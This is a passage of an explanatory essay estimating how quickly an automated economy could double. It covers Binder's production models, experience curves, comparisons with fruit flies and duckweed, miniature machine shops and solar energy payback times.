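All these results assume today's production methods, which firms chose when workers were expensive. In the third part of the series, Binder estimates what would happen if firms redesigned production for cheap labour, using only existing or historical technology.

The most certain gain comes from removing things that exist only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. With only this change and construction as fast as in the best current projects, growth at emergency use reaches 0.88 a year. Firms could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because it would be a negligible part of the capital stock for almost all its useful life. Firms could also use more labour and less equipment, since robots and computers would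 do a worker's job for about 8% of the current wage.

Old methods become attractive for the same reason. American industry in 1947 used more workers and less capital for each unit of output, and its Von Neumann growth rate was more than twice today's. For each of 97 comparable products, Binder's model uses the cheapest method from five years between 1947 and 2017. Combined with the other changes, this raises growth to between 1.7 and 1.8 a year. Binder's central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months, if no output is consumed.

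Much of that range is uncertain. The evidence on how readily firms swap equipment for labour comes from small changes in wages, and Binder extrapolates it to a fall of more than 90%. The gain from better management is modest, which matters for the factory-accounts estimate. The best tenth of plants in a typical industry produce at least 50% more than the average from the same inputs, and Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap between good and bad plants. Davidson and Hadshar's one-year figure depended mostly on a much larger gain from AI management, but Binder reaches a similar doubling time without so large a gain.

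### Possible growth and likely growth

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder for Forethought about the series. Vasco Grilo, who shared the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". That seems right, because the tables show how fast machines could multiply if they needed no human help, but not when, or whether, robots will reach that point. *The AI Industrial Explosion* partly concedes this, calling a forecast that full automation won't happen "a claim about technology rather than economics".

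Binder's case that growth would actually happen rests on two arguments that the input-output model does not test. The first is that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that the displaced workers could learn the remaining jobs and would be in the right places to do them. The second is that bans would not last long, because any state or country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than those that didn't.

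## How short the doubling time could become: learning curves, animals and energy

Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double every four to eight months using production methods that exist now or existed in the past. Davidson and Hadshar expect doubling times to fall eventually to days or weeks, and Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for weekly doublings. Doubling this quickly would require robots, factories and power plants that take far less work, material and energy to build.

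### Experience curves

An experience curve is the observed pattern that unit cost falls by a fixed proportion each time cumulative production doubles. The price of solar panels, for example, fell by about 20% with each doubling of installed capacity, according to Scientific American's *AI’s Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution*, so three doublings roughly halved it.

If robots and factories become half as expensive to build, the same output builds twice as many of them, and the growth rate doubles. The important number is therefore k, the number of times production must double to halve the cost. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data for robots, so they collected values of k from other industries.

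| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost (k) | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24 to 50% |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7 to 50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13 to 29% |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 | 50% |

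Their range of one to five doublings is somewhat optimistic, since k reaches 10 in three of the sectors. The rows for agriculture, chips and the whole economy also count doublings of cumulative research spending instead of production. Davidson and Hadshar think this is reasonable because robot research should grow in step with the number of robots, but counting research spending may explain the extreme figure for chips. A LessWrong commenter estimated that chip costs usually fall 20 to 30% per doubling of production, about as much as the costs of other products.

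If production grows by a factor F, the doubling time T falls from its starting value T₀ to

T = T₀ × F^(−1/k)

Davidson and Hadshar start from a doubling time of one year and from the 100,000 or fewer humanoid robots built so far. They expect energy to set the final limit, because Earth would become too hot to live on if it generated much more energy than it receives from the Sun. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the planet. If robots were as efficient as the human body, which uses 100 watts, 5% of that power could run 10^14 of them, a billionfold increase from 100,000.

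| k | Doubling time after a billionfold expansion | Doubling time after a 550-fold expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 100 days |
| 3 | 9 hours | 44 days |
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 16 hours |

The middle column follows their method, although they round the results to "a few days", "a few hours" and "less than a second". The last result, 0.03 seconds, can't be right, since light takes longer than that to cross the Earth. At least for low values of k, the formula stops making sense long before production has grown a billionfold.

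The calculation in the right-hand column, which Davidson and Hadshar don't make, has the same end point of 10^16 watts but starts from the 18 terawatts (1.8 × 10^13 watts) that the world uses today, which leaves room for only a 550-fold expansion. This is a better starting point because the one-year doubling time describes physical capital as a whole, most of which is not humanoid robots. The world has been making steel and machine tools for a long time, so doubling their cumulative production again takes an enormous amount of output. Humanoids could get cheaper quickly because so few have been built, but in Binder's model the cost of robots has little effect on growth. Even a 550-fold expansion may be too much, since Binder calculates that efficient solar panels covering all the world's land would deliver 6 × 10^15 watts, 60% of the assumed limit.

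With the larger starting point, experience curves alone don't give doubling times of days unless k is close to 1. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that other kinds of capital may have less favourable curves than robots and hold back growth, and that an explosion that starts closer to the Earth's limits has less time to accelerate. Some costs may also stop falling. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the physical minimum energy, and Binder notes that this ratio has barely changed in decades.

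### Whether smarter AI would learn faster

These curves come from industries run by people. One LessWrong commenter argued that superintelligent AI would need fewer doublings to halve a cost, because it would learn more from each unit it built. Davidson expected a one-time gain instead. If AI learns ten times as much from each robot, it might reach a one-month doubling time with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, but each later doubling would cut costs by the same proportion as before. A permanently steeper curve would mean AI's advantage over people keeps growing, from 10 times as much learning per robot to more than 1,000 times, and Davidson saw no reason to expect that.

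The commenter replied that very large advantages do occur. Modern engineers can calculate the strength of a rope bridge and build a sound one on the first attempt, while earlier cultures might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson partly agreed, saying that the scientific method made people much better at learning from experiments and that AI might discover something comparable. Such a discovery could look like one huge gain or like a steeper experience curve. Davidson also guessed that experience curves flatten as a technology nears its limits, and that they might flatten sooner for human engineers than for AI.

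The disagreement matters much less over a 550-fold expansion than over a billionfold one. If k is 3, a one-time tenfold gain in learning shortens the final doubling time after a 550-fold expansion from 44 days to 21. A steeper learning curve, with k at 2 instead, shortens it to 15 days. After a billionfold expansion, the doubling time is 4 hours with the one-time gain and 17 minutes with the steeper curve.

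### Fast-breeding animals

Some living things already replicate in days or weeks. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar think they may be too simple to build an economy. A useful replicator would need to make the machines that make all other machines. It might have something like an instinct to stop reproducing and start building, or take instructions from AI. Davidson and Hadshar therefore looked for the fastest-breeding animals with brains, because brains let animals respond to what they sense in more sophisticated ways.

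At 29°C a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay 100 eggs a day. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that if every egg survives, one pair could become 202 adults in eight days, doubling every 1.2 days. In their main text they give this more loosely as "days". They also offer rats as a more cautious comparison, because fruit flies are weak and have very simple minds. Rat populations can double in about six weeks.

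The researcher Carl Shulman had made a similar comparison in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Some complex organisms can copy themselves in days, so a few months could be a conservative estimate of how long a machine economy would take to copy itself.

However, a brain may not be enough. Davidson and Hadshar point out that fly brains, unlike computer chips, have no code in which to write programs, so AI could not simply tell flies what to build.

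Davidson no longer calls these speeds an upper bound. A LessWrong commenter objected to that label and thought the animals' speeds were instead the minimum that superintelligence could reach. Davidson rejected this too, because such simple animals may be unable to rebuild an economy.

The animals' food is a bigger problem for the comparison. Another LessWrong commenter estimated that animals need about 1 megajoule (MJ) to make a kilogram of new tissue, because their food already contains amino acids and other complex molecules. Industry starts from ore and needs about 100 MJ per kilogram. The commenter also estimated that machines handle 1 to 10 watts per kilogram of their own weight. At that power, a machine needs between four months and three years to process the energy for its own replacement. At 1 MJ per kilogram, it would need 1 to 12 days. The extra energy needed to start from ore could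 therefore explain most of the difference between a factory and a fruit fly.

Davidson objected that plants make their own food from sunlight, yet duckweed still doubles in hours or days. The commenter put duckweed's doubling time at 1.3 to 4.5 days, and replied that the plant has almost no stems or roots to maintain and takes its carbon from the air and its minerals from water. It doesn't have to extract metal from rock. Binder makes a related point about algae, which can double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity, hold up large structures or carry energy over long distances.

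One proposal was to grow robots from biological material. A thousand engineered "fruit flies" weighing a milligram each, doubling every two days, would have enough mass for 10 billion robots of 100 kilograms after 100 days. The flies would then merge into larger bodies through metamorphosis. One critic pointed out that metamorphosis normally changes a single animal rather than joining millions together, and that bigger, more sophisticated organisms tend to reproduce more slowly. Another thought that designing such creatures would require a superintelligent understanding of biology.

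### Smaller machines

Carl Feynman, an engineer, took the idea that smaller things replicate faster and applied it to ordinary metalworking. Feynman estimates that one machinist would take about a year to build a copy of a complete machine shop. If every machine is a fifth of its normal size but its parts move at the same speed, the parts travel a fifth as far, so each operation takes a fifth of the time. Working day and night makes the job four times faster, while clumsy robot arms make it half as fast. Together, these changes give a doubling time of about five weeks.

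Feynman's proposed machine shop is a metal box a metre wide, weighing about 50 kilograms. An AI in a remote data centre would operate it. Its first products would be tiny, but the boxes could first multiply at small scale and later build full-sized machines.

The box depends on a larger economy for its steel, lubricant and roughly a kilogram of electronics and other parts. Critics on LessWrong thought Feynman underestimated how hard it would be to supply those parts. One argued that industry is already a self-replicating factory, and that engineers chose plastics and carbide cutting tools because they work better than steel, so a simplified version would be less efficient. Feynman answered that hardened steel can cut softer steel, and that the aim was the shortest replication time.

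Shrinking doesn't speed up everything, either. Feynman names ovens and electric motors as exceptions and guesses that a steel mill must melt at least a cubic metre at a time because smaller batches lose heat too quickly.

The case for much smaller machines is weaker. The commenter who compared ore with food argued that tiny machines obstruct each other when they pile up, so the pile sheds heat no faster than one large machine. Microscopic replicators would also have to carry all their production equipment, much of it idle at any moment, and could not survive conditions like those in a steel furnace. In reply to an earlier version of this argument, Davidson said that a hummingbird's metabolism is about 100 times as fast as an elephant's. The commenter accepted that size matters but thought the shape of the whole system matters more, since large machines can also spread out over the ground.

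Binder's figures suggest that machine tools would not be the main obstacle even at normal size. In an automated US economy, the machine-tool industry could produce enough to replace its own capital in about a month, including its indirect inputs. Energy takes much longer. Feynman's box draws 3 kilowatts continuously, so if the number of boxes doubled every five weeks, their power supply would have to double just as often.

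### Energy payback time

Energy payback time is how long an energy source takes to produce the energy used to build it. A LessWrong commenter cited a review that put it at one to four years for solar panels, and a Brazilian study that found about half a year for wind turbines. The commenter concluded that a solar-powered factory would need at least a year to copy itself. That limit is slightly too strict, because doubling can take less time than payback. Paybacks of one to four years allow doubling times of 0.7 to 2.8 years, which still rules out doubling in weeks. Another commenter replied that these figures describe current panels, and that no law of physics prevents a payback of a day or two.

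Binder tests this in the fourth part of the technical series. With today's large solar farms, power generation in an electrified US economy takes 1.6 years to replace its own capital, far longer than any other industry Binder lists. But most of a solar panel's material helps it survive outdoors for decades, and a fast-growing economy has little need for that durability.

Binder's panel is a plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and fix with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, lasts a year and produces an average of 40 watts per square metre at a sunny site. Making it takes 4.1 MJ per square metre, which the panel generates in a little over a day. With cables, power converters, batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line included, the whole system takes about 10 days to generate the energy used to make it. Without storage or long-distance transmission,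 it would take 1.7 days.

The factories that make all this also take energy to build. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new, so they have had little time to repay that energy. Their average age is 1/g, where g is the growth rate. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes 16 days to process as much energy as went into building it. If the economy grows by 5% a day, the average cell is 20 days old, and building it adds 80% to the energy cost of the aluminium. Summing this effect over all 36 manufacturing steps gives

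payback time = 10.4 + 154g

with time in days. Since g can be at most 1 divided by the payback time, the highest growth rate solves 154g² + 10.4g = 1. The answer is 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days.

| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make the solar grid | 7 days |
| The grid, with processing delays | 9 days |
| The grid and its factories, without delays | 13 days |
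| The grid and its factories, with delays | 16 days |
| The grid and factories like today's, without delays | 32 days |

Binder also tried designs with and without batteries and long transmission lines, and added up to 12 days of transport and waiting at every link in the supply chain. The shortest doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month.

The design depends on technology that is not yet ready. Its solar cells stack two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, and no one has deployed them at large scale. Its batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but tests have shown only hundreds of hours. The AI model Claude sized the factories and estimated how long they would take to build, and Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously. Even if the factories were as heavy as today's, though, the doubling time would rise only to about a month (last row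 of the table).

The panels would later exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium, at around 100 terawatts, which is between two and three doublings from today's energy use. Seawater could supply more iodine at a higher cost, and Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible.

Nanotechnology might not be much faster. If it had to store power overnight and move it across a country, it would have most of the same overhead, and doubling would still take weeks. If it could do everything locally, Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days for energy production.

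All these figures are limits for the energy sector alone. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up, but thinks vehicles, robots and chips could be slower because they need longer supply chains and more advanced factories. One sign of this is that, within the solar grid, the plant that makes silicon power switches takes 151 days to process as much energy as went into building it, more than nine times as long as the aluminium cell. In Binder's model of an automated economy that otherwise uses today's methods, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, so the economy would still take five and a half months to double.
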